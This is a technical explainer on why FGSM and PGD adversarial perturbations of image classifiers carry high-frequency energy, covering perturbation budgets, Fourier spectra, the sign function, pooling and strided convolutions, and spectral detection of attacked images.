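# Why FGSM and PGD perturbations are rich in high frequencies, and how spectral energy can reveal them

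## Pixel budgets, attacks and image frequencies

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker adds noise so faint that a person notices little or nothing, but the classifier changes its label. Two standard methods for generating this noise are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Against ordinary classifiers, both tend to produce noise with far more fine detail, relative to its total strength, than a photograph has. Several research groups have tried to detect attacked images by looking for this excess. Judging how well this works requires some arithmetic about perturbation size and image frequencies.

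### How big is a small change?

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, scaled here from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Colour images have three numbers per pixel, so an image from CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image.

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is the largest absolute value among its entries. An ℓ∞ budget ε therefore limits how much any single pixel value may change, but not how many values may change. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and its square is the energy of the perturbation. Changing one CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 and changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 use the same ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 norms are about 0.03 and 1.74.

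Under a pixel budget of ε, a perturbation of n pixel values has an energy of at most nε², which it reaches only when every entry is +ε or −ε. Even this maximum is small compared with the energy of an image. For ε = 8/255, it is roughly 0.001 per pixel value, or 0.4% of the 0.25 per pixel value in a uniform mid-grey image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the precision of digital images to justify limiting the change to each pixel value separately. Images often use 8 bits per value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier should not react to changes that the file format would discard. This is a good argument for a budget below 1/255, but it does not cover 8/255, which is justified by what people can see. Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, used 0.03, close to 8/255, as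 a size that fools the network without visibly distorting the image.

### FGSM and PGD

Both attacks start from the classifier's loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker changes the pixels to raise the loss and leaves fixed the network weights that training adjusted to lower it. To choose the pixel changes, the attacker uses the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value.

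FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. The sign function turns every positive gradient entry into +1 and every negative one into −1, whatever its size, and leaves zeros unchanged. The perturbed image must also remain a valid picture, so implementations clip values that leave the permitted range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. Pixels already close to black or white may therefore move by less than ε.

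Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how such tiny changes can do damage. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, so a perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ, where w is the list of weights. The largest increase within the budget ε comes from δ = ε · sign(w) and equals εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with a budget of 8/255 the largest increase is about 96 times m. Each pixel value changes only slightly, but all the changes raise the output. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

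Deep networks are not linear, but the 2014 paper's hypothesis was that they are close enough for the same trick to work. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 made one of the networks of the time misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images. (0.25 is a generous budget, though MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white and stay readable.)

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes as the image moves. PGD therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the version that became standard:

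xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips any pixel value that is more than ε from its original back to the limit. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. Without the projection, seven such steps could move a value by 14, which exceeds the budget. Harder and colleagues also use the basic iterative method (BIM), which is nearly the same procedure without the random start.

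The extra steps buy strength. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist perturbations, and it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Their training method, adversarial training, looks for weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

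In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the perturbed images handles the outer minimum. A standard model is a network that has not been trained this way.

### A picture as a sum of waves

Frequency in an image means how quickly brightness varies from place to place. A clear sky varies slowly and has low frequencies, while grass or fabric varies over a few pixels and has high ones. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform makes this exact. It takes a square picture f with N pixels on each side and gives a complex number for every pair of whole numbers k and l from 0 to N − 1:

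F(k, l) = Σₘ Σₙ f(m, n) · e^(−2πi(km + ln)/N)

Each pair (k, l) stands for a pattern of stripes, with k cycles along one side of the picture and l cycles along the other. The magnitude of F(k, l) gives the amount of that pattern, and the phase, or angle, of F(k, l) gives the position of the stripes. The squared magnitudes form the power spectrum. For colour images, researchers usually transform each channel separately.

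Three simple pictures give a feel for it.

- **A constant image.** If every pixel has the value 1, the only non-zero coefficient is F(0, 0), which equals N². For every other pair the terms of the sum point in all directions around a circle and cancel.
- **A checkerboard.** Let the pixels alternate between +1 and −1 in both directions, with N even. Now everything cancels except F(N/2, N/2), the coefficient for the fastest possible alternation in both directions. There the wave flips sign exactly when the picture does, so every product is +1 and the sum is again N². An ordinary checkerboard of zeros and ones has a constant part too, and so has two non-zero coefficients.
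- **A single bright pixel.** One pixel has the value 1 and the rest are 0. The sum has a single term of magnitude 1, whatever k and l are, so all frequencies are present in equal amounts. Moving the pixel changes the phases and leaves the magnitudes alone.

MIT's lecture slides *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025) derive the transforms of a constant image and a single pixel in full. Their formula divides the sum by the number of pixels, a convention that scales all coefficients equally and so does not change the shape of the spectrum.

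Parseval's theorem ties the two descriptions together. The energy of the pixels equals the energy of the coefficients, up to a fixed factor:

Σ |f(m, n)|² = (1/N²) · Σ |F(k, l)|²

For a 32 × 32 image, N² is 1,024. The constant image and the ±1 checkerboard each have an energy of 1,024, all at frequency zero for the constant image and all at the highest frequency for the checkerboard. The bright pixel has an energy of 1, spread equally over all 1,024 frequencies. Limiting a perturbation's energy therefore doesn't limit its frequencies. An attacker with a given ε could in principle brighten every pixel by ε or add a ±ε checkerboard, and both perturbations would have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

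The transform's index k runs to N − 1, but frequency rises only until k = N/2 and then falls. For a single row of pixels, replacing k by N − k in the exponent introduces a factor e^(−2πim), which equals 1 for every whole m, so what remains is the original wave with the sign of i reversed. Because the pixels are real numbers, this reversal turns F(k) into its complex conjugate, which has the same magnitude. In a row of 32 pixels, index 31 is therefore the same slow wave as index 1, running backwards. The highest frequency is at index 16, where the wave completes one cycle every two pixels. The Python library NumPy stores its output in this order, with the positive frequencies first and the negative ones after them.

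In two dimensions, the coefficient at (k, l) has the same magnitude as the one at (N − k, N − l), except that an index of 0 stays 0 instead of becoming N. The raw output has low frequencies in the four corners and high frequencies in the middle. Most published plots shift the array to put frequency zero at the centre.

### Photographs and flat noise

Slow variation dominates photographs because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have similar brightness. Averaged over many pictures, the power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the distance from frequency zero, so doubling the frequency cuts the power per coefficient to about a quarter. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan show the same decline in average amplitude, with most of the energy at low frequencies. Individual images, such as a close-up of gravel, can differ from this average.

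Independent random noise, by contrast, has a flat spectrum on average. Suppose each pixel has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of the others. In the average of |F(k, l)|², all products of two different pixels vanish and each of the N² pixels contributes σ², so the result is N²σ² at every frequency. The spectrum of any one sample will be bumpy, but it has no trend from low to high frequencies.

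Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) made this comparison on CIFAR-10 in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They reasonably concluded that "high-frequency" should be a relative term, because natural images concentrate at low frequencies. By that definition, noise with a flat spectrum is high-frequency, and so, in their measurements, are PGD perturbations of a standard model.

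In a 32 × 32 spectrum with frequency zero at the centre, the central square of half the width contains 16 × 16 = 256 of the 1,024 coefficients, or a quarter. Noise with a flat spectrum has equal average energy in each coefficient, so three quarters of its energy lies outside the square, simply because most of the coefficients are there. For an idealised image whose energy follows 1/f² exactly, the share outside the square is only about 21%, excluding the mean brightness.

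In the same idealised image, noise can be negligible overall and conspicuous in one part of the spectrum. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, independent noise of +8/255 or −8/255 at each pixel has about 1.6% of the image's energy around the mean. The noise power is 0.03% of the image's power at one cycle per image, about 8% at 16 cycles along one axis, and about 16% in the far corner of the spectrum. These figures are averages. At each frequency, the transform of the attacked image is the sum of two complex numbers, one from the image and one from the noise, and in a particular picture they may reinforce or partly cancel each other.

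Papers also define "high" differently, so their percentages are comparable only if they measure the same region of frequencies. To measure the high-frequency share of an image corruption, Yin and colleagues kept a square 27 coefficients wide around the highest frequency and discarded the rest. Flat noise scores 71% on that measure, close to the 75% above. But the filter discards everything that varies slowly along either axis, including the finest possible vertical stripes, which lie well outside the central low-frequency square.

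### Detectors and their scores

A detector scores each image by how likely it is to be perturbed, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. A robust classifier tries to label each image correctly whether or not it is perturbed, and does not flag it.

A detector's AUC and false-alarm rate describe how well it works. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen perturbed image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. AUC covers all possible thresholds, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but anyone running a detector has to pick one threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags at that threshold.

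The false-alarm rate matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them perturbed, and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector will flag about 500 clean images a day and at most ten perturbed ones. Accuracy does not reveal this problem when half of the test images are perturbed, as in the balanced datasets that Harder and colleagues built by pairing each perturbed image with its clean original.

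## One gradient-sign step, worked by hand

FGSM solves a small optimisation problem exactly. Write g for the input gradient at the original image and gᵢ for its entry at pixel value i. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by approximately

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g·δ = Σ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while every |δᵢ| stays at or below ε. Because the budget applies to each pixel value separately, the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. Term i is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then contributes ε|gᵢ|. Together these choices give

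δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain of ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

Here ‖g‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. The size of a derivative affects the gain but not how far the pixel value moves.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker must keep ‖δ‖₂ below some r, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the rest. The best perturbation is then r · g/‖g‖₂, a scaled copy of the gradient, and its power spectrum has the same shape as the gradient's. The sign step gives small derivatives the same weight as large ones because its budget applies to each pixel separately. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) notes that the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label, uses the raw gradient, while ℓ∞ attacks have kept the sign even though it discards the derivatives' sizes.

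For logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the pixels through a fixed curve, the sign step is exactly the most damaging perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the formula relies on a linear approximation and is only as accurate as that approximation.

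### Eight pixels

Suppose one row of an image has the gradient

g = (4, 3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, −3, −4)

The values are strongly positive on the left and strongly negative on the right, with a faint ripple in between. (Real gradients have thousands of entries, and this row exaggerates the effect to make it easy to follow.) Taking signs gives

sign(g) = (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1)

Difference energy, the sum of squared differences between neighbours, measures how rough each row is. The gradient's seven differences are −1, −3.1, 0.3, −0.3, 0.2, −3.1 and −1, whose squares sum to 21.44. The gradient's energy is 50.07, so the ratio of difference energy to energy is about 0.43. In the sign pattern, five of the seven neighbouring pairs have opposite signs, and each adds 2² = 4 to the difference energy, for a total of 20. The pattern's energy is 8, so its ratio is 2.5. Multiplying the pattern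 by ε scales both energies by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. A row of eight independent random signs has an average ratio of 1.75, and a strictly alternating row has a ratio of 3.5.

The four middle pixels cause the jump. They hold 0.14% of the gradient's energy but half of the sign pattern's energy. They contribute only 0.5 to the total ‖g‖₁ of 14.5, or about 3% of the attack's gain. The attacker still moves them by the full ε, because it can't transfer unused allowance from one pixel to another.

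The Fourier transform of the row shows the same shift:

| Cycles per row | Share of gradient's energy | Share of sign pattern's energy | Average share for random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 36% | 7% | 25% |
| 2 | 48% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 15% | 43% | 25% |
| 4 | 1% | 25% | 12.5% |

The two highest frequencies go from 15% of the energy to 68%.

These results depend on the ripple in the gradient. Without it, the gradient might be (4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3, −4), whose ratio is 0.17. Its signs are four pluses followed by four minuses, which have a ratio of 0.5. Taking signs triples the roughness, but the result is still far smoother than random noise.

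### Correlated neighbours and smooth waves

Two idealised cases give exact figures for how much roughness the sign function can add. In the first, the gradient values at two neighbouring pixels follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and correlation ρ. The correlation between their signs is then

(2/π) · arcsin ρ

The physicist J. H. Van Vleck found this "arcsine law" in 1943. Mathematicians know it as Grothendieck's identity, and *Covariance estimation under one-bit quantization* (2021) uses it to recover correlations between data values when only their signs are kept.

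The law has a short geometric proof. We can scale both values to variance 1 and write them as U = X and V = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · Y, where X and Y are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. U changes sign across one line through the origin and V across another, and the angle between the lines is arccos ρ. The signs therefore disagree with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so the average product of the signs is 1 − 2 arccos(ρ)/π = (2/π) arcsin ρ. *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026) derives the same formula from the probability that both values are positive, 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

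Taking the sign reduces a correlation ρ between neighbours from 0.9 to 0.71, or from 0.5 to 0.33. In a long row, the ratio of difference energy to energy is 2(1 − ρ), so for an initial ρ of 0.9 it nearly triples, from 0.20 to 0.57, but stays well below the ratio of 2 for independent noise. Even weak positive correlations are only partly reduced, because (2/π) arcsin ρ is always at least about 64% of a positive ρ.

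The law also gives the whole spectrum if the gradient has the same statistics everywhere in the image. The arcsine has the series

arcsin ρ = ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + …

and applies to pixels at any distance from each other, each distance having its own ρ. The first term reproduces the gradient's correlations, and so its spectrum, with 2/π or 64% of the sign pattern's energy. The other 36% comes from the higher powers. Cubing a correlation makes it die away faster with distance, which means a broader spectrum. Signs thus spread about a third of the energy across a wider range of frequencies and leave the remainder distributed as it was.

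The second case is a gradient that consists of one smooth wave. Its sign is a square wave, +1 for half of each cycle and −1 for the other half:

sign(sin t) = (4/π) · (sin t + (sin 3t)/3 + (sin 5t)/5 + …)

The power in each component is proportional to the square of its amplitude. The fundamental, which has the original wave's frequency, has 8/π² or 81% of the power, the wave at three times that frequency has 9%, and the one at five times has about 3%. If the wave takes 32 pixels to complete a cycle, taking the sign raises the ratio of difference energy to energy from 0.04 to 0.25. A square wave has sharp edges, but most of its pixels equal their neighbours.

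Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, ran into this leakage when they built a version of PGD confined to chosen frequencies. They took the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of the gradient, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves. They then set the unwanted frequencies to zero, transformed back and took the sign. Taking the sign carried some low-frequency content into the high frequencies, so the ℓ∞ perturbations did not stay strictly within the chosen set. The ℓ2 perturbations did stay within it, because that version rescales the gradient instead of taking its sign.

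Real gradients are not Gaussian, and the sign function alters them more than the Gaussian calculation suggests. In *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) computed the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign pattern, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Over 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, with the gradient taken from three networks combined, the cosine averaged 0.64, compared with √(2/π), about 0.80, for a Gaussian gradient with many entries. The square of the cosine is the share of the sign pattern's energy that points along the gradient, so that share falls from 64% to roughly 41%. A low cosine means that a few gradient entries are large and many are tiny, as in the eight-pixel row.

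The gradient signs of a real network keep some spatial structure. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) studies attackers who see only the classifier's label and have to guess the gradient's signs. In its experiments, the gradient's spatial correlations persisted after the signs were taken, so one of its starting guesses gives a whole block of pixels the same sign. This guess would have no advantage if each pixel's sign were independent. When an FGSM pattern does come close to independent noise, the gradient must have been rough before its signs were taken, and the layers of a standard network tend to make it rough.

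### How large is the perturbation?

A perturbation of ±ε on each of n pixel values has an ℓ2 norm of ε√n. Many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, so n = 150,528. With ε = 8/255, the norm is 12.2. An image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5 has a norm of 194, so the perturbation's norm is about 6% of the image's. This percentage doesn't depend on image size, because it equals ε divided by the image's root-mean-square value.

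*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) describes FGSM and PGD patterns as small in ℓ2. That is fair relative to the image, but wrong for FGSM relative to the budget, because a full sign pattern has the largest ℓ2 norm the budget allows. Here the norm is 12.2, so the energy is 12.2², or about 148, which is about the same as turning 49 black pixels fully white. Changing those pixels would leave a visible speckle, whereas FGSM spreads the same energy evenly over the whole picture.

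Fine-grained perturbations are also harder to see. At a viewing distance where the eye blends each 4 × 4 block of pixels into a single spot, independent changes of ±8/255 average out to about ±2/255 per block, while a smooth change of 8/255 keeps its full size. Grass, fabric or foliage in a photograph can mask what remains. Some attacks are small enough to be hard to see even without these effects. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph by changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

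Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) argued roughly that adversarial noise has high frequencies because it has to be invisible, but the proof they gave in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* does not support this. They stated, without a test on viewers, that people perceive low frequencies better than fine noise, and they added the proof to show why attackers should prefer high frequencies. They proved that the sum of absolute pixel changes is at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency coefficient. The same inequality holds for every other frequency, because each Fourier coefficient is a sum of the pixel changes multiplied by numbers of magnitude 1, so it gives an attacker no reason to choose one frequency over another.

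Maiya and colleagues argue that an imperceptible perturbation need not be high-frequency. They found that low-frequency perturbations of photographs from the larger datasets can also go unnoticed, though they support this with example images rather than a study of viewers. The FGSM formula supports their reasoning, since it contains ε and the gradient but no term that favors patterns that are hard to see.

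### A pattern that only looks random

To the eye, an FGSM perturbation can pass for the output of a random number generator. Its effect on the classifier is very different. Take random noise r whose entries are +ε or −ε with equal probability. The average of g·r is zero and its standard deviation is ε‖g‖₂, whereas the sign pattern gives ε‖g‖₁. The advantage of FGSM over one standard deviation of random noise is therefore

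‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂

For the eight-pixel row this is 14.5/7.08, or about 2. That isn't much, and one random pattern in 256 would match FGSM exactly. But the ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. For a Gaussian gradient it is √(2n/π), which comes to about 310 for a 224 × 224 colour image. If the cosine is 0.64, as in Zhang and colleagues' measurement, the figure at that image size is nearer 250. In either case no practical amount of random sampling would find a comparable pattern. (These are gains in the linearised loss. The real loss curves away from the straight line, so the ratio of actual damage will differ.)

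Reversing every sign gives the perturbation −ε · sign(g), which has the same ℓ∞ norm, ℓ2 norm and power spectrum as the FGSM perturbation. To first order, it lowers the loss by as much as FGSM raises it. The effect on the loss depends on how well the perturbation aligns with the gradient, which can't be determined from the perturbation's power spectrum alone.

In the model for 3s and 7s, the gradient at every image is a multiple of the same list of weights. FGSM therefore gives every 3 the same sign pattern and every 7 the same pattern with opposite signs. The pattern is not random, but Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a human observer would not readily connect it with the difference between the two digits.

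"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests whether training on random noise protects a network. A network trained on MNIST digits with a random change of +0.25 or −0.25 at each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images with the same size of change per pixel. A larger network trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9% of them. The effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, so the first network's training included almost no changes like the ones FGSM makes.

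Many different perturbations of one image can be effective against a deep network. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points around the same image. The final perturbations reached similar losses, even though they were nearly at right angles to one another and about as far apart as random points within the budget. Two PGD perturbations of one image may therefore have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel.

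### Why PGD leaves some pixels inside the bound

In PGD, whether a pixel value reaches the perturbation limit depends on how consistent its gradient signs are from step to step. Corbino's PGD starts at the original image and takes 20 steps of 2/255, with a limit of 16/255. A pixel value needs at least eight steps in one direction to reach the limit, and each step in the other direction sets it back by 2/255. If it takes twelve steps up and eight down without reaching the limit along the way, it finishes 8/255 above its original value.

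If a pixel's gradient sign never changes, the pixel reaches the limit after eight steps and the projection holds it there for the other twelve. If the sign were decided by a coin toss at every step, the pixel would have only about a 7% chance of finishing at either limit, and a perturbation made of such pixels would have less than a third of the energy of a full sign pattern. Real PGD lies between these extremes because the gradient changes as the image moves but isn't independent from one step to the next. Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations correlated less with the original gradient as they grew larger, and some even pointed against it.

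Pixels with small derivatives are probably the most likely to stop short of the limit, because a slight change in the gradient can reverse the derivative's sign. In the eight-pixel row these are the ripple pixels, which supply nearly all the roughness. That fits Corbino's finding that PGD leaves a fainter high-frequency trace than FGSM. A random start adds more values between the limits, because the attack then begins from arbitrary offsets instead of zero.

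### PGD without the sign

An attacker might do better without the sign function if it gives tiny derivatives too much weight. *Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective* (Wang, Cornelius and colleagues, 2020) addresses this question indirectly by introducing Spectral PGD, an attack that changes an image's DCT coefficients instead of its pixels. Each step moves the coefficients along the gradient of the loss with respect to those coefficients, converts the result back to pixels and clips it to the usual ℓ∞ budget.

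They then proved that the detour through frequencies makes no difference. Let z be the list of DCT coefficients and A the matrix that turns them into pixels, so that x = Az. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇ₓL. A step of size α in the coefficients therefore changes the pixels by

A · αAᵀ∇ₓL = α∇ₓL

because A is orthogonal, meaning that AAᵀ is the identity matrix. Spectral PGD is ordinary PGD with the sign function removed. The same argument fails when the sign is present, because the signs of a list of pixels and the signs of its DCT coefficients generally describe different perturbations. Taking signs pixel by pixel is a choice of coordinates, and it affects the spectrum.

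Wang and colleagues compared the attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained, with a budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy fell as follows:

| Attack | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step size 2/255 | 80.0% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| PGD, step size 8/255 | 62.7% | 46.6% | 46.1% | 45.9% |
| Spectral PGD (no sign) | 56.8% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 45.7% |

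The comparison with small-step PGD is uneven at first, because that attack can move a pixel by only 2/255 in its first step. Against PGD with steps of 8/255, dropping the sign still gains six percentage points after one step. After 20 steps the three attacks are practically equal, with small-step PGD reaching the highest loss by a narrow margin. Spectral PGD also used momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps. Adding momentum had cut the network's accuracy under that attack from 48.5% to 45.7%, while ordinary PGD worked best without it. Momentum therefore contributed to the equal result after 20 steps, but not to the gain after the first step, when there were no earlier gradients to average.

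They conjectured that the early lead arises because a derivative close to zero is more likely to change sign once the image moves, so a pixel with such a derivative should move less. This agrees with their histograms for ten images, which show that after one step, Spectral PGD had left more pixel values inside the bound than PGD with steps of 8/255.

By the last steps, though, most of Spectral PGD's pixel changes had also reached +ε or −ε. The step size accounts for much of this. Because the derivatives are so small, the attack multiplied the gradient by 75 million on the 0–255 brightness scale. A pixel that starts from its original value needs a derivative of only about one ten-millionth to reach the limit of 8 in a single step. Clipping larger steps to that limit keeps only the sign of the derivative, as the sign function would. An ℓ∞ attack can therefore end with something close to a sign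 pattern without using the sign function, because if the loss keeps rising in one direction, the attack keeps moving each pixel that way until it reaches the limit.

Wang and colleagues also used the method to question whether adversarial perturbations must have high frequencies. For one randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image, they plotted the gradient with respect to each DCT coefficient and found large values at both high and low frequencies, with many at low ones. One image is weak evidence, and the plot shows the gradient before it is clipped or its sign is taken. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every input gradient is as rough as the noise FGSM makes from it.

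## Pooling, strides and small filters as sources of rough gradients

To compute its input gradient, a network starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the last layer's values and carries it back through each layer to the pixels. In a convolutional network, neighbouring pixels often receive noticeably different gradients even though they feed into nearly the same later values, largely because of the layers that shrink the image. ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier with 50 layers, takes a picture 224 pixels wide and halves its width five times, down to a 7 × 7 grid.

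### Max-pooling has one winner

Max-pooling shrinks a grid by replacing each small window, often 2 × 2, with its largest value. A window holding 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 has an output of 0.7. A tiny increase in the 0.7 raises the output by the same amount, while a tiny change to any of the other three values has no effect. If the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 4, the four values receive gradients of 0, 4, 0 and 0. Average-pooling, which outputs the mean of the window, would give each value a gradient of 1.

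Suppose the gradient is 1 at every pooling output, which is as smooth as a gradient can be. Average-pooling passes it back as a constant 1/4, with all its energy at frequency zero. Max-pooling passes it back as a grid with a single 1 in each window and zeros elsewhere. The mean is still 1/4, but it accounts for only a quarter of the energy. If the maxima fall at random positions within their windows, about 89% of the remaining energy lies outside the central low-frequency square, compared with 75% for white noise.

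The derivative is correct, although papers often call such patterns artefacts. For small enough changes, the output depends only on the largest value in the window.

### Strides separate neighbouring pixels

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each stop it outputs the weighted sum of the pixels underneath. The stride s is the distance between stops. For a single row of pixels,

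y(m) = Σₐ w(a) · x(sm + a)

and the gradient that reaches pixel p is

∂L/∂x(p) = Σₘ w(p − sm) · ∂L/∂y(m)

With a stride of 1, every weight contributes to the gradient of every pixel away from the border. With a stride of 2, pixel p connects to output m through weight number p − 2m, which is even when p is even and odd when p is odd. Even pixels therefore receive gradient only through even-numbered weights, and odd pixels only through odd-numbered ones. Neighbouring pixels share no weights, so nothing in the layer makes their gradients similar. In two dimensions the pixels fall into four such groups, which receive gradient through 4, 2, 2 and 1 of the nine weights in a 3 × 3 filter.

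Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a small example. They apply the kernel

(1, 1; 1, −1)

with stride 2 to a 16 × 16 image of ones and add up all the outputs, so that the derivative with respect to each output is 1. The windows cover the image without overlapping, and the gradient is simply the kernel repeated 64 times, with three 1s and a −1 in every 2 × 2 block. A quarter of its energy is at frequency zero. The rest is split equally between vertical stripes, horizontal stripes and a checkerboard, all of which alternate from one pixel to the next. With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the border would receive 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the same kernel would produce a constant gradient there.

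A 1 × 1 filter with stride 2 is more extreme still, because it uses one pixel in four and ignores the rest. *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) points out that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such filters. A parallel branch also carries gradient to the values these filters skip, but the values on the fixed grid receive extra gradient. The paper demonstrates the resulting noise by using gradient descent to reconstruct a picture from the intermediate activations of an untrained ResNet34, and compares this network with a ResNet34 that shrinks its grids by bilinear interpolation, which takes weighted averages of neighbours.

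If earlier layers have shrunk the image to a quarter of its width, a pattern that repeats every two positions inside the network repeats every eight pixels in the image. The finest patterns therefore come from the strides and pooling nearest the input, where the image has been shrunk least. *Checkerboard-Artifact-Free Image-Enhancement Network Considering Local and Global Features* (2020) concludes that checkerboards affect most convolutional networks in common use, because layers that shrink the image are common, appearing in VGG, U-Net and ResNet.

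### Following the gradient through ResNet50

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Saliency Strikes Back* to find out why heat maps that explain a classifier's decision tend to be speckled when they are built from the input gradient. For each gradient map, they averaged the size of the Fourier coefficients at every distance from frequency zero. They then took the mean over 1,000 images and fitted a straight line. A steeply negative slope means little high-frequency content, and the amount increases as the slope approaches zero.

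They traced the gradient of a ResNet50 from the prediction back towards the pixels. The slope of the line fitted to the gradient's frequency spectrum jumped towards zero at each max-pooling step between the network's blocks and stayed roughly level inside each block. A checkerboard pattern appeared after the first of these steps but was absent nearer the prediction. The size of each jump is hard to interpret because the gradient's grid grows at each pooling step, so the line is fitted to more frequencies. Comparing different networks at the same layer avoids this problem. The slope changed in much the same way in an untrained ResNet50 with random weights as in the trained one, while the gradient of a version with average-pooling had less high-frequency content throughout.

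Muzellec and colleagues name max-pooling as a primary source of rough gradients. Their ResNet50 experiment can't establish this alone, since the average-pooling version also removed the strided convolutions. VGG16 is a better test because only max-pooling shrinks its feature maps. There, the slope again jumped at every max-pooling layer, and the convolutions in between smoothed the gradient somewhat. Average-pooling cut high-frequency power below the level the convolutions left. Moving the max-pooling window by one position at a time instead of two also made the gradient smoother, though moving it by four made little further difference. Selecting a single maximum and skipping positions therefore both seem to contribute to the roughness.

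### Grids in attacks on street scenes

If the layers determine part of the gradient's pattern, attacks on one network should resemble each other whatever the image. *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (Kapoor, Bär and colleagues, 2020) found this in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The researchers attacked two networks on 2,975 street scenes from German cities and averaged the spectra of the perturbations. The average spectrum for ICNet, which processes the scene at three resolutions, had a regular grid of peaks, while the one for FCN, a simpler design, had a box shape.

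The shapes persisted across images and four kinds of attack with quite different aims. For ICNet, raising ε from 5 to 20 on the 0–255 scale, or the number of steps from 10 to 50, affected only how pronounced the grid was. The grid depended on the network itself. ICNet resizes its data by interpolation at six places, and smoother interpolation methods weakened the grid.

Kapoor and colleagues also built a Wiener filter, which weakens each frequency according to how much noise it usually contains. A filter fitted only to a version of FGSM with momentum improved ICNet's accuracy, measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions, by an average of eight percentage points across all the attacks. That was slightly better than a filter fitted to all the attacks together, so the attacks' spectra must have had a lot in common.

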